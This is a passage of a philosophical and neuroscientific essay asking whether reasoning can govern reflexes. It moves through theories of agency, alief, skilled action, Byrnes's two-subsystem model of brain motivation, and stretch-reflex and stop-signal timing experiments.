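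A policy is a general plan, such as wearing a seat belt on every trip. Bratman later described self-governing policies, which concern how much weight to give a desire in one's reasoning. A man who knows he is vengeful might adopt a policy of never treating a desire for revenge as a reason to act, though the desire itself may remain as strong as ever.

This gives Bratman a reply to Watson that doesn't depend on ranking one desire above another. Many philosophers who follow John Locke think that links such as memory and carrying out earlier intentions make someone the same person over time. Policies create many such links. A self-governing policy can represent where the agent stands because it helps make her a single agent over the years, which a passing craving doesn't. Bratman also keeps a form of Frankfurt's satisfaction, but bases it on the absence of conflict with the agent's other self-governing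 policies.

The woman with the lenses could adopt a policy of leaving the blink alone outdoors, holding her eyelid at the mirror, and not treating the urge to pull away as a reason to give up. Such a policy describes her attitude much better than a single second-order desire for or against blinking. But she can't reduce the blink's weight in her reasoning, because it has none. The policy governs how she treats the urge and what preparations she makes, and it changes the reflex itself only if those preparations do.

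Plans also raise the problem of when to reconsider them. A person who reopened every decision would get no benefit from planning, but one who never did would carry out foolish plans. According to Edward Hinchman's *Receptivity and the Will* (2009), the difficulty is to reopen deliberation only when the self that made the judgement or formed the intention isn't trustworthy. Because the question is whether to deliberate at all, he argues, a non-deliberative form of intelligence has to settle it, namely a sensitivity to evidence that one's earlier self is unreliable. This sensitivity is subtler than an alarm in Sloman's sense, but it too interrupts the agent's settled course and starts her thinking again. If Hinchman is right, even very reflective self-government depends on something that works without reflection.

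### Korsgaard and the constitution of the agent

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from a feature of human consciousness, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Once people ask this, they can't answer from the impulse alone. Korsgaard argues that they have to answer by a principle, and that their principles express the identities they value, such as being a parent or a doctor.

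*Self-Constitution* (2009) goes further and claims that choosing in this way is what makes her a single agent. Korsgaard contrasts two models of the soul. In the combat model, reason and passion fight and the stronger wins, which leaves it unclear where the person is in the fight. In the constitutional model, which she takes from Plato, appetite makes proposals and reason decides on them. The resulting action belongs to the whole person because it comes from her procedure for deciding, just as a law belongs to a whole city and not to the faction that wanted it. On this picture, Watson's question about which desire speaks for the agent is the wrong question, because no single part of her does.

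Korsgaard thinks other animals act too, with their instincts serving as their principles. A hare that bolts from a shadow acts as its nature prescribes, and the response is fully its own. A person, however, can ask whether bolting is justified, and until she has an answer, the impulse to bolt is only a proposal. But a reflexive blink happens without a decision, so it never enters her deliberation as a proposal. Korsgaard's account applies easily to the fear that follows a loud bang, which leaves time for a decision, but it can cover the startle itself only through what the person decides about it before or afterwards.

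Others have objected that the standard is too high. McDonald argues that Korsgaard's approach leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or irrational actions, and recommends that Kantians look to Frankfurt instead. If an action is fully a person's own only when it comes from a well-ordered constitution, someone who lashes out can excuse the act as not fully her own. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, distinguishes the ability to act on deliberation from the ability to recognise reasons as reasons, and explores how someone might reason about what to do without seeing that reasoning as a justification. If these abilities are separate, an agent could work out how to manage a reflex, and succeed, without asking whether she had good reason to.

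### The glass walkway

All these accounts work best when a response agrees with the agent's considered view, or at least comes to agree with it in time. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) collected cases where it doesn't. One comes from the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends about 21 metres from the canyon's rim, with a drop of some 1,200 metres below. A reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a security guard with the other, afraid to move to the middle. Even people who walk confidently to the middle often feel dizzy and afraid, although nobody would step onto the glass if they seriously doubted that it would hold.

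Gendler concludes that the visitors have another mental state besides their belief that the walkway is safe, and she calls it an alief. An alief is a cluster of a representation, a feeling and a readied movement that tend to occur together, set off by some feature of the surroundings or of the person's own thoughts. On the Skywalk the cluster is roughly a cliff edge, fear, and backing away. Gendler reaches this conclusion after rejecting the familiar explanations for the visitors' hesitation. They aren't trying to fool anyone, and they aren't deceiving themselves, since they readily affirm that the walkway is safe. They aren't playing the odds, and they don't feel they have been lucky when they get back. They haven't forgotten the glass beneath them, or they would do something more drastic than hesitate.

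An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin shows how little aliefs depend on what a person accepts as true. Subjects watched an experimenter pour sugar from one box into two bottles, then labeled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a glass sweetened with sugar from the second bottle, because the word "cyanide" affected them despite the "not".

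An alief isn't strictly a reflex, because it readies a movement without carrying it out, and many aliefs are learned, such as the one that made Gendler search her bag for a wallet she knew was at home. Gendler traces others to the experience of a person's ancestors, and the fear of a sheer drop is presumably one of these. The walkway is still a hard case for a theory based on endorsement, because the visitor rejects the response, understands what causes it, and has it anyway. She can't stop it by deciding to, just as she can't decide to believe that the glass is made of paper.

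But a reflective agent can still manage some of her automatic responses, much as she might train a dog. Gendler suspects that she herself could cross such a bridge to catch a train only with her eyes shut, which removes the trigger. To reach a child in danger, she would cross with her eyes open, though still shuddering. With practice the hesitation may fade, because repeated crossings build new associations. Gendler also mentions people who set their watches five minutes fast. They remember that the watch is wrong, but seeing the later time still makes them hurry. Someone who tries to trick herself into a belief has to hide the trick from herself, but she can manipulate her aliefs with full knowledge of what she is doing.

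Gendler also argues that aliefs drive much ordinary behaviour, but her evidence for this is weaker. She relies on experiments by John Bargh and others, including one in which people walked more slowly to a lift after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2012 with automatic timing and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they found slowing when the experimenters expected it. The walkway and bottle examples don't depend on these results. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real category but denies that it explains as much as Gendler claims.

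Another reply is that the trembling visitor doesn't simply believe the glass is safe. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses the Skywalk to argue that what a person believes depends on how she acts as well as on what she affirms. If so, the conflict isn't between the visitor's considered view and something foreign to it. This would be a problem for Frankfurt and Korsgaard, who both need the agent to have a fairly clear standpoint from which to accept or reject a response. But the reply seems less plausible for Gendler's own shudder on the way to the child, since she trusts her life to the glass at every step.

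### Is skilled action already rational?

Hubert Dreyfus thought philosophers generally greatly overstated the role of reflection in competent behaviour. In his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he accused John McDowell of believing a "Myth of the Mental", according to which rational thought pervades everything people do. His favourite evidence was expertise. A chess master playing at a few seconds a move responds to the position without working through reasons, and someone leaving a room goes through the door without thinking about it. Dreyfus held that adults share this absorbed coping with animals and infants, and that conceptual thought is built on it.

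He also thought that reflection can ruin a skill. The baseball player Chuck Knoblauch began to throw wildly to first base on easy plays, when he had time to think, but he could still make hard plays that gave him no time to think.

McDowell answered that he had never meant rationality to be detached, and Dreyfus's 2007 response quotes him as saying that a detached conception of the mind is exactly what he opposes. McDowell thinks Knoblauch's case shows that thought can harm a skill when it is detached from the activity, not that skilled activity is mindless. A dog and a person may catch a frisbee by very similar means, but the person knows that she is catching it and can say why. McDowell thinks her rationality is at work in the catch even if no one asks her to explain it.

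McDowell doesn't require an agent to have a word for everything she does. A review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, Joseph Schear's collection of essays on McDowell's debate with Dreyfus, gives the example of a person who sees a shade of colour she has no name for but can still remember it and reason about it. A pitcher can likewise think about "that way of turning the wrist" and practise it. McDowell and Dreyfus both claim Aristotle's support. His term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, covers a good person's ability to respond immediately to what a situation demands. Van Grunsven's *Two Forms of Deliberation* compares their readings and sides with McDowell.

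Hard-wired reflexes fall largely outside this dispute. A startled person who is asked why she jumped will name a cause, such as a slammed door, rather than a reason. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe used this kind of question to separate intentional actions from involuntary ones. So McDowell's argument covers the catch but not the startle. Dreyfus, by contrast, needs to explain why a goalkeeper's dive is skilled and a spectator's flinch is not, since both are immediate, unreflective responses to a ball. He can say that practice has refined the dive, but then his account is about habits rather than hard-wired reflexes. Neither philosopher gives much reason to think that an untrained flinch is rational.

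### Railton's regress

Even so, unreflective competence may matter more to reflection than defenders of reflection tend to admit. Peter Railton argues in *How to Engage Reason* (2004) that deliberation couldn't start without it. Suppose someone acts for a reason only if she first judges the reason to be a good one. Judging is also something she does, for good or bad reasons, so the same requirement applies to it. She must first judge that her reasons for the judgement are good, and before that she must make yet another judgement, so she would never act. At some point she has to respond to a reason correctly without first judging that she should.

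Lewis Carroll had told a similar story about logic in 1895. A tortoise accepts that A is true and that if A is true then Z is true, but asks why he should accept Z. Achilles adds the premise that if both of those are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts that too and repeats his question. Adding premises will never make him draw the conclusion, because drawing a conclusion is something a thinker does, not another premise to accept.

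The regress supports the claim that an agent can govern her responses without commanding each one. It also rules out an ambitious version of the view, on which a response counts as the agent's own only if she has first reflected on it. If unreflective responses can be good responses to reasons, it is less clear what reflective endorsement adds. Luthra (2013), in *Embodied Rational Agency*, goes further and counts non-rational bodily capacities, such as the ability to put one foot in front of the other, as part of human agency.

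The competence that Railton's argument requires adjusts to reasons, so the argument doesn't show that deliberation rests on reflexes. A fluent driver brakes for a child but not for a plastic bag, even if she thinks about neither. A blink reflex, by contrast, closes the eye against both grit and a contact lens. Reflection has more to add when a response can't make such distinctions, because someone has to notice that the lens is harmless and deal with the blink.

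### What would count as failure

The accounts disagree about when an agent has failed to govern a reflex, and some of them disagree sharply.

| Account | An agent fails to govern a reflex when |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt on volitions | It moves her in a way she doesn't want to be moved |
| Frankfurt on guidance | She couldn't correct it, even if she never needs to |
| Watson | It makes her do what she sees no value in doing |
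| Bratman | It keeps defeating a policy she is satisfied with |
| Korsgaard | It produces behaviour without her deciding as a whole |
| Gendler | It conflicts with her beliefs and she can neither retrain it nor hold it in check |
| McDowell | She can give only its cause and no reason for it |
| Dreyfus | Reflection gets in the way of a response that was working |
| Railton | It stops answering to the reasons, whether or not she has reflected on it |

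Several of these entries are extrapolations, since Watson, McDowell and Dreyfus weren't writing about reflexes.

Suppose that after three weeks the woman can put her lenses in. She holds her upper eyelid up with a finger, and the eye stays open although the lid still twitches against it. Her policy has succeeded, so Bratman could count this as self-government. She is also good at suppressing the contrary impulse, which is Gendler's standard for a person whose automatic responses and beliefs disagree. On the guidance account, she guides the opening of her eye but not the twitch. For McDowell, she can still explain the twitch but not justify it, however well she manages it.

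The accounts divide differently over a goalkeeper who has trained himself not to shut his eyes as the ball arrives, but has never thought about why he should keep them open. Dreyfus would see nothing missing. Railton would ask only whether the goalkeeper still shuts his eyes when a stone comes at his face. Frankfurt would ask whether the goalkeeper cares which way he responds. If he doesn't, he is a wanton in this respect, even though his reflexes are excellent.

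## The view that reason and reflex are parts of one mechanism

Asking whether reasoning can govern a reflex assumes that the two are separate, an assumption some philosophers and scientists reject. They argue that reasoning has no goals until something else supplies them, and that in animals those goals come from the same hard-wired machinery that produces reflexes. If so, reasoning and reflex are parts of one mechanism, and it would make little sense to ask which part is in charge.

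### Hume on reason and the passions

David Hume gave the classic argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his account, people use reason to discover what is true and what causes what. A thirsty man can learn by reasoning that there is water behind a door, but this moves him to act only because he has a desire that the water would satisfy.

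Hume counted some calm states, such as a settled concern for one's own good, among the passions. He thought that people who believe their reason has defeated a passion have usually mistaken a calm passion for reason. The planner at the grating is in a similar position to the thirsty man. It ranks routes by how well they lead to a destination, but someone has to give it the destination.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed an account of the mechanism, which Hume did not have, in a series of posts that he revised in 2026. He studies where brains get their motives because he thinks someone may eventually build AI that works like a brain, and that its builders will have to give it motives too. He presents the model as his current view rather than a consensus in neuroscience, and jokes that the field never has one.

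### Two subsystems

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain according to whether a part has to learn to be useful. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Evolution supplied its learning rules and large-scale wiring, but its first outputs are random and become useful only with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth. It contains many specific rules, such as "when cold, get goosebumps", and Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which form to attach in which state.

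Each subsystem has its own senses. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The visual cortex couldn't serve as this detector. It may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the individual's experience, so the genome can't specify where to attach the escape circuit. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus. The neuroscientist David Linden considers this duplication clumsy, but Byrnes would deliberately build it into a machine, because hard-wired detectors can recognise a predator on the first encounter while learned ones can recognise something as specific as the smell of one particular tree.

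The mouse's escape is a simple reflex, but the Steering Subsystem also sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem. He argues that the cortex runs similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people, and that a squirrel learns to bury nuts largely because its brainstem rewards different things than a person's does.

### From a thought to a verdict

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, yet people have strong feelings about all of them. Byrnes explains this with a loop that connects learned thoughts to fixed circuits.

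Suppose someone at a desk thinks of going to a café for cake. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces this thought, constrained by what the person can see and already knows. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors then each predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps, or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes calls these predictions, taken together, a scorecard. The Steering Subsystem can't process the idea of a café, but it has evolved circuits that respond to a prediction that a sweet taste is coming soon.

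Its fixed circuitry combines the scorecard with its own readings of pain, hunger and so on. The outputs include hormones, some muscle commands, and a valence, a single value for how good the thought is overall. A thought with a high valence persists, can start to control behaviour, and prompts further thoughts. If the valence is very low, the thought is discarded and the Thought Generator produces another, such as going to the gym instead. The signals also correct the Assessors' predictions and teach the Thought Generator to produce thoughts with a higher valence.

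Byrnes believes this comparison of one thought after another is very old. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines first one path and then the other. He suspects the mechanism descends from something like the way bacteria swim, going straight while conditions improve and turning in a random direction more often when they worsen.

On this model, a long deliberation is a series of such rounds. Each thought, including any thought about one's own reflexes, needs a favourable valence to last, so the drives influence reasoning throughout and not only once it reaches a conclusion.

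### Deferring and overriding

The fixed circuitry often has no direct evidence about whether a thought is good. For example, someone who feels cold may spend thirty seconds climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater before anything pleasant happens. According to Byrnes, a Thought Assessor predicts that the plan has a positive valence, and the Steering Subsystem passes on that prediction unchanged. He calls this defer-to-predictor mode. Once the sweater is on, the Steering Subsystem detects warmth through its own senses and outputs its own value, which he calls override mode. Here the fixed circuit overrides a learned prediction, whereas a planner that suppresses a cliff reflex overrides a fixed circuit.

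Byrnes suspects that real brains mix the two modes. Let g be the learned guess, s the value that the fixed circuitry calculates for itself, and w, between 0 and 1, the extent to which it defers. The valence v is then

v = wg + (1 − w)s

In an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they kept away from it. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats salt-deprived. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it, although they had never tasted salt in that state. On Byrnes's account, the learned guess about the lever was still bad, say −0.6, but another Assessor predicted a taste of salt, which the fixed circuitry of a salt-deprived animal might rate at +0.8. If the learned guess has a weight w of 0.25, the valence is −0.15 + 0.6 = 0.45, and the rat approaches. The animal's goal changed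 because its body's needs changed, before it could learn that the salt would now taste good. A follower of Hume would expect this, though an appetite for salt is an easier case than a sense of justice.

Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain how a fear can fade. The psychiatrist David Burns recalls that at school he was afraid of heights but wanted to join the stage crew of a play. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away, about 15 minutes later. As Byrnes reads the story, Burns's Assessors kept predicting danger because nothing around him changed, until a circuit in the brainstem overrode them and calmed his body. The mismatch then retrained the Assessors. Burns's reasoning contributed the decision to stay on the ladder. The story fits the model well, but it is one man's memory, and other theories of learning can explain it too.

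### Tears on demand

Few people can cry just by deciding to, as they can raise an arm, but the Thought Assessors make it possible indirectly. An Assessor that predicts crying can use any activity in the Thought Generator as input, and over the years it learns which ideas tend to come before tears. Byrnes gives the example of kittens shivering in cold rain. The neurons that represent this scene help a person recognise it and reason about it. Once the Assessor has learned the connection, activating those neurons also makes it predict tears, and if the Steering Subsystem defers to the prediction, the person cries. An actor who needs to cry can therefore imagine the kittens.

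This is the reverse of trigger avoidance, because the actor deliberately supplies her nervous system with the trigger. It gives her some control over an involuntary response without changing its hard-wired part. But that control depends on what her Assessors have learned and on whether the fixed circuitry defers to them. The model gives no reason to expect the same control over a circuit that runs straight from a hard-wired detector to a response, as the mouse's escape circuit does.

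### The hunger striker

A person on hunger strike for freedom may say that the desire to eat comes from the body and the desire for freedom from reason. Byrnes thinks this report is honest but misleading about how the brain works. He asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. Any answer will involve something else the striker cares about, which raises the same question. The questions can end only at something that just feels good or bad, and he thinks an innate drive must be behind that feeling. So the conflict is between two innate drives, as it is in someone who is both hungry and sleepy.

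When hunger conflicts with sleepiness, the stronger feeling usually wins. But a hunger striker who wants freedom may plan ahead to resist hunger, by announcing the strike in public or asking friends to keep food out of the house. The striker doesn't plan nearly as carefully to satisfy the hunger. If both desires come from the same simple circuitry, this difference needs explaining.

Byrnes's explanation is that such plans require the striker to think about herself, for example as someone who will be tempted tomorrow. People strongly associate thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others, and those thoughts trigger social instincts such as pride. Pride adds valence to a plan to hold out but would add little to a plan to make oneself eat, so hunger is at a disadvantage whenever the striker starts to reflect.

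This part of the theory is less secure than the rest. A castaway who rations her biscuits also uses foresight to resist hunger, though she has nobody to impress. Byrnes could reply that she still imagines an audience, but Hume's calm concern for one's own future seems a simpler explanation. Byrnes has rewritten the discussion several times, most recently in June 2026.

His main conclusion doesn't depend on the role of pride. People learn the concepts of "me" and "my urges" within the Learning Subsystem, and he sees no reason to think that the division between them matches the division between the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. On this view, reflective endorsement is also a thought with a valence, so it can't independently settle which drive should win.

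### A thought of altering one's own drives

Byrnes gives the example of a person who thinks, "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem." The Thought Assessors reduce this to a scorecard, as they would any other thought. The Steering Subsystem applies its fixed rules to the scorecard and may well assign the thought a strongly positive valence. If so, the thought persists and the person begins to act on it.

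Byrnes recommends picturing reason and reflex as "two interconnected gears in a single machine." He says that anyone who sees the clever part of the brain as outwitting the stupid part has misunderstood the model. Outwitting requires two agents with opposed aims, but the original thought and every later step of the plan survived only because the Steering Subsystem gave them a high valence. The Steering Subsystem also has no model of itself and no goals for the future, so it has no aim that the plan could defeat, not even to stay as it is.

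The GLP-1 drugs discussed in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) already provide a milder case. Doctors prescribe them for obesity, and they have recently shown success against addiction. Hundreds of groups of cells in the Steering Subsystem have receptors for these drugs, and so do parts of the Learning Subsystem. A drinker who takes one to weaken her craving is adjusting her own drives. On Byrnes's model, she can carry out this plan only because her drives, as they were before the drug, gave it a high enough valence. The example doesn't show whether an agent would have an incentive to protect its drives from such changes.

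### Evidence from cells and circuits

In 2023, several teams published maps of the cell types in the whole mouse brain. They found the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Chen and Macosko attribute this to a difference between the brain's learning and innate subsystems. A learning region can grow by adding copies of the same few components, whereas a region full of separate innate rules needs special parts for each rule. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing.

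They express the difference as a power law. If a region has N neurons and T types of neuron, then T grows roughly in proportion to N^a, where a is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem. A region with ten times as many neurons would have only about twice as many types if a were 0.3, but about 16 times as many if a were 1.2.

Experiments on single circuits provide more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko report that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or the state that accompanies social isolation. Patients have felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when surgeons stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated animal seek company, and David Anderson's found others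 that control mating.

These findings make it hard to maintain that innate drives are only about food and safety. They don't show that every human goal comes from such a drive, because a circuit that can produce a motive need not be the only source of motives. They also provide little evidence about the Thought Assessors or the scorecard. The *Asterisk* essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory "far from validated in its details". Chen and Macosko's article has not yet been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support, because they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The 2023 maps don't have this problem, but other theories could explain them.

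### Does the source of a motive govern it?

Even if all of a person's motives come from hard-wired drives, her reasoning might still determine what those motives lead her to do, including which of her reflexes she retrains. Similarly, a sailing boat gets all its motion from the wind, but its crew can steer it to a harbour upwind.

Defer-to-predictor mode strengthens this objection. A reader asked Byrnes whether, in that mode, all the information that selects the next thought comes from the Learning Subsystem, and he agreed that it basically does. So for the thirty seconds on the stairs, the learned part seems to govern. Byrnes can reply that earlier overrides trained the predictor's guess, and that the fixed circuitry may stop deferring at any moment. That gives the Steering Subsystem a veto and a lasting influence on what the person learns, but not a policy, since on his own account it has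 no understanding of the world.

Whether reason can govern reflex then depends largely on what governing requires. If a part of the brain must originate its own goals to govern, then no part governs any other in Byrnes's model. But for most practical purposes, it is enough that reasoning about a response can reliably change it. The actor who thinks of kittens to make herself cry on stage meets that standard, whatever made her want to cry.

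In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx separates motive and reward in another way, proposing that reward signals are evidence about a quantity called basic value, and that the mind aims at this quantity rather than at the signals. A reward would then be like a fuel gauge reading. A driver wants fuel in the tank, and she can discount the gauge once she knows that it sticks. Similarly, a visitor to the glass walkway could treat her fear as a faulty reading, without needing a rival drive to oppose it. But the mind must get its representation of basic value from somewhere, and Byrnes could answer that this representation is also innate.

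### Rationalist replies to Hume

Rationalists in ethics deny Hume's starting point, that reason can't motivate anyone by itself. Thomas Nagel considered prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A traveller who has just eaten might buy a sandwich because she will be hungry on tomorrow's train. She wants to buy it, but Nagel argued that such a desire may simply result from recognising a reason. If so, the fact that a desire accompanies every action doesn't show that the desire came first. Korsgaard added in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that Hume had assumed that reason deals only with truth and with means to ends. If there are also rational principles about which ends to pursue, then a rational person is someone they can move.

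Byrnes answers the case of the traveller by pointing out that a thought can include its own purpose. "I'm going to the gym so that I can get fit" is a single thought, and its second half can have enough valence to outweigh the first. Buying tomorrow's sandwich would work the same way. A rationalist can accept this as an account of how reasons cause action, because any judgement that moves a hand has to act through some circuit. The disagreement is about whether the circuit makes the purpose worth pursuing or only responds to worth it already has.

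Byrnes also uses an example from machine learning, MuZero, a program that learns games such as chess and plans its moves with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. That is true of MuZero, but its designers built it only to pursue reward, so it is weaker evidence that every possible reasoner needs a reward to care about anything.

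### The disputed boundary

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes says he can't tell how many neuroscientists would accept his division, because few of them discuss the question. He expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex, and from researchers who compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. The division also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers sit on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes replies that his division doesn't depend on which parts evolved first, since the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

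He supports the claim that the cortex starts out useless by citing Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's movements and that researchers have often credited it with what the brainstem does. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so he also doubts that genes could specify each cell's connections. This argument works against detailed genetic wiring of the cerebellum, but a compact genetic rule might still give the cortex a few useful biases at birth.

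The Steering Subsystem isn't completely fixed. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive after it has won many fights, and another in rats that increases the appetite for salt after repeated salt deprivation. He compares these circuits to counters in a program, each with perhaps one adjustable value, whereas the cortex adjusts an enormous number. He accepts that there could be cases in between but says he has found the distinction clear in practice.

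Hume's claim could be true even if Byrnes is wrong about where the boundary lies. If Pinker is right that evolution built motives into the cortex, reasoning would still get its goals from hard-wired machinery, but in a different part of the brain. Pinker's view would be a bigger problem for the scorecard, which Byrnes introduced because the genome can't specify where the cortex will store a concept such as "friend". If the genome could build in that concept, it could also wire a response directly to it.

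## Whether reasoning is fast enough to intervene

Physiologists have measured how long reasoning and reflexes take, which matters whether or not the two belong to one mechanism. The timing matters most for overriding a reflex, since the other ways of governing it can begin before it is triggered.

### The stretch reflex

When something suddenly stretches a muscle, the muscle contracts against the stretch. In the knee jerk, for example, the doctor's hammer pulls on a tendon, which stretches the thigh muscle. In the arm, the muscle's activity comes in stages, which researchers record with electrodes on the skin. *Effects of Perturbation Velocity, Direction, Background Muscle Activation, and Task Instruction* (Weinman, Arfa-Fatollahkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual time windows for these stages.

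| Response | Time after the stretch | Does an earlier instruction change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-latency | 20–50 ms | Not in the classic experiments |
| Long-latency | 50–100 ms | Yes |
| Voluntary | From about 100 ms | Yes |

*Perturbation Predictability Can Influence the Long-Latency Stretch Response* reports that, in one group of 15 people, the first response in the wrist started after an average of 27.5 milliseconds and the second after 49.8. The same people took between 141 and 155 milliseconds to react to a sound.

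The short-latency response is fast because its signals travel only to the spinal cord and back. The long-latency response normally involves the brain's motor cortex as well. Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, cites evidence from people with Klippel-Feil syndrome, whose nerve fibres from the motor cortex branch to both sides of the body. When experimenters stretched a finger muscle in one hand, the short-latency response appeared only in that hand, but the long-latency response appeared in both. The long-latency signal must therefore have reached the motor cortex before it came back down.

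In 1956 the physiologist P. H. Hammond told people either to resist a sudden pull on the arm or to let go. The instruction changed the long-latency response but not the earliest one. Pruszynski lists nine later studies in which a person's intention also affected the long-latency response. *Temporal, but not Directional, Prior Knowledge Shortens Muscle Reflex Latency* describes an experiment by Lee and Tatton in which an instruction to resist also strengthened the later components but left the short-latency ones unchanged.

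Weinman and colleagues had a robot bend the wrists of 13 people 240 times each. Before each movement, the participants knew whether to yield to it or keep applying the same force. In one of the two muscles recorded, the long-latency response to a stretch was larger when people kept up the force, but only if the muscle was already working. The lack of effect in a relaxed muscle is unsurprising, since keeping up a force of zero is much the same as yielding.

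Evarts and Tanji trained monkeys to either push or pull a handle when it moved suddenly. Although the monkeys knew from an instruction well in advance which action to perform, neurons in their motor cortex at first responded in much the same way for both actions, about 20 milliseconds after the handle moved. The neurons' activity began to depend on the instruction at about 40 milliseconds, and the activity of the arm muscles did so at about 70. Pruszynski and his colleagues later found similar timings.

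Hammond's participants had their instructions before the pull, and in the 50 milliseconds after it nobody weighed up whether to resist. His finding fits Loeb's definition of a reflex as a response that people can modify only beforehand, so it isn't an example of an override.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect is a change to the reflex itself. Lee and Perreault (2019), in *Stabilizing stretch reflexes are modulated independently from the rapid release*, describe two responses in the long-latency window, one that steadies the limb and another that quickly releases an action the person had already planned. Someone who has prepared to resist may therefore produce a larger response without any change to the steadying reflex. Pruszynski reports that Shemmell and colleagues found some support for separate mechanisms. Disrupting the motor cortex with magnetic pulses changed the part of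 the response that depended on the stability of the surroundings but not the part that depended on the instruction.

In recent experiments, preparation sometimes altered even the earliest response. In Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou's *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* (2025), people held a robotic handle while one of two targets lit up. After 250 to 500 milliseconds, the robot pushed the hand 3.5 centimetres, and only then could they reach for the target. A strong stretch reflex would hinder a reach that lengthens the muscle, so the researchers compared each muscle's reflex before reaches that would lengthen it with its reflex before reaches that would shorten it.

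In the 16 people analysed, 300 milliseconds of preparation were enough to change the short-latency response at the back of the shoulder. The chest muscle's response changed only with 350 milliseconds of preparation, and only when the robot wasn't already pulling against the muscle. The short-latency response at the front of the shoulder never changed. An earlier study, *Assistive Loading Promotes Goal-Directed Tuning of Stretch Reflex Gains*, had also found weaker early reflexes before reaches that would stretch the muscle. Preparation may act through the sensors inside the muscle, since *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* reports that their sensitivity depends on the coming movement.

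These results support tuning, but they only weakly support reflective reasoning. The participants chose to reach for a target, and presumably none of them thought about their stretch reflexes. Preparing the reach adjusted the reflex whether or not they knew they had one.

### A race between going and stopping

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to find out how long it takes someone to cancel an action. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard version in which a participant presses a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow. On a quarter of the trials, crosses replace the arrow after a short delay, and the participant must try not to press.

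A successful stop produces no movement for the experimenter to time. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan offered a way round this with a model of two processes racing each other. The arrow starts a process that ends in a key press, and the stop signal starts another that ends in cancellation. If T is the time the response would take, D the delay before the stop signal, and S the stopping time, the response escapes when

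T < D + S

Suppose a person's response times follow a normal distribution with a mean μ of 450 milliseconds and a standard deviation σ of 80, and that their stopping time is 220 milliseconds. The share of responses that escape is then

P = Φ((D + S − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For a delay of 200 milliseconds, the stopping process finishes at 420 milliseconds, which is 0.375 standard deviations below the mean, so about 35% of responses escape.

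| Delay before the stop signal | Stopping process finishes at | Responses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 320 ms | 5% |
| 200 ms | 420 ms | 35% |
| 230 ms | 450 ms | 50% |
| 300 ms | 520 ms | 81% |

Experimenters do this calculation in reverse to estimate the stopping time. They lengthen the delay after each successful stop and shorten it after each failure, often by 50 milliseconds, until the person fails about half the time. They then subtract that delay from the median response time, a method described in *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*. In this example, the stopping time is 450 − 230 = 220 milliseconds.

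The estimate relies on some doubtful assumptions. It treats stopping time as constant. *Stopping eyes and hands* considers this unlikely to be strictly true, though the estimates are usually stable anyway. The model also assumes that the two processes don't affect each other, but both of those studies report evidence that they do. The stopping process may also sometimes fail to start. In the example, people should almost never press the key when the crosses appear at the same moment as the arrow, but Verbruggen and colleagues note that some still do.

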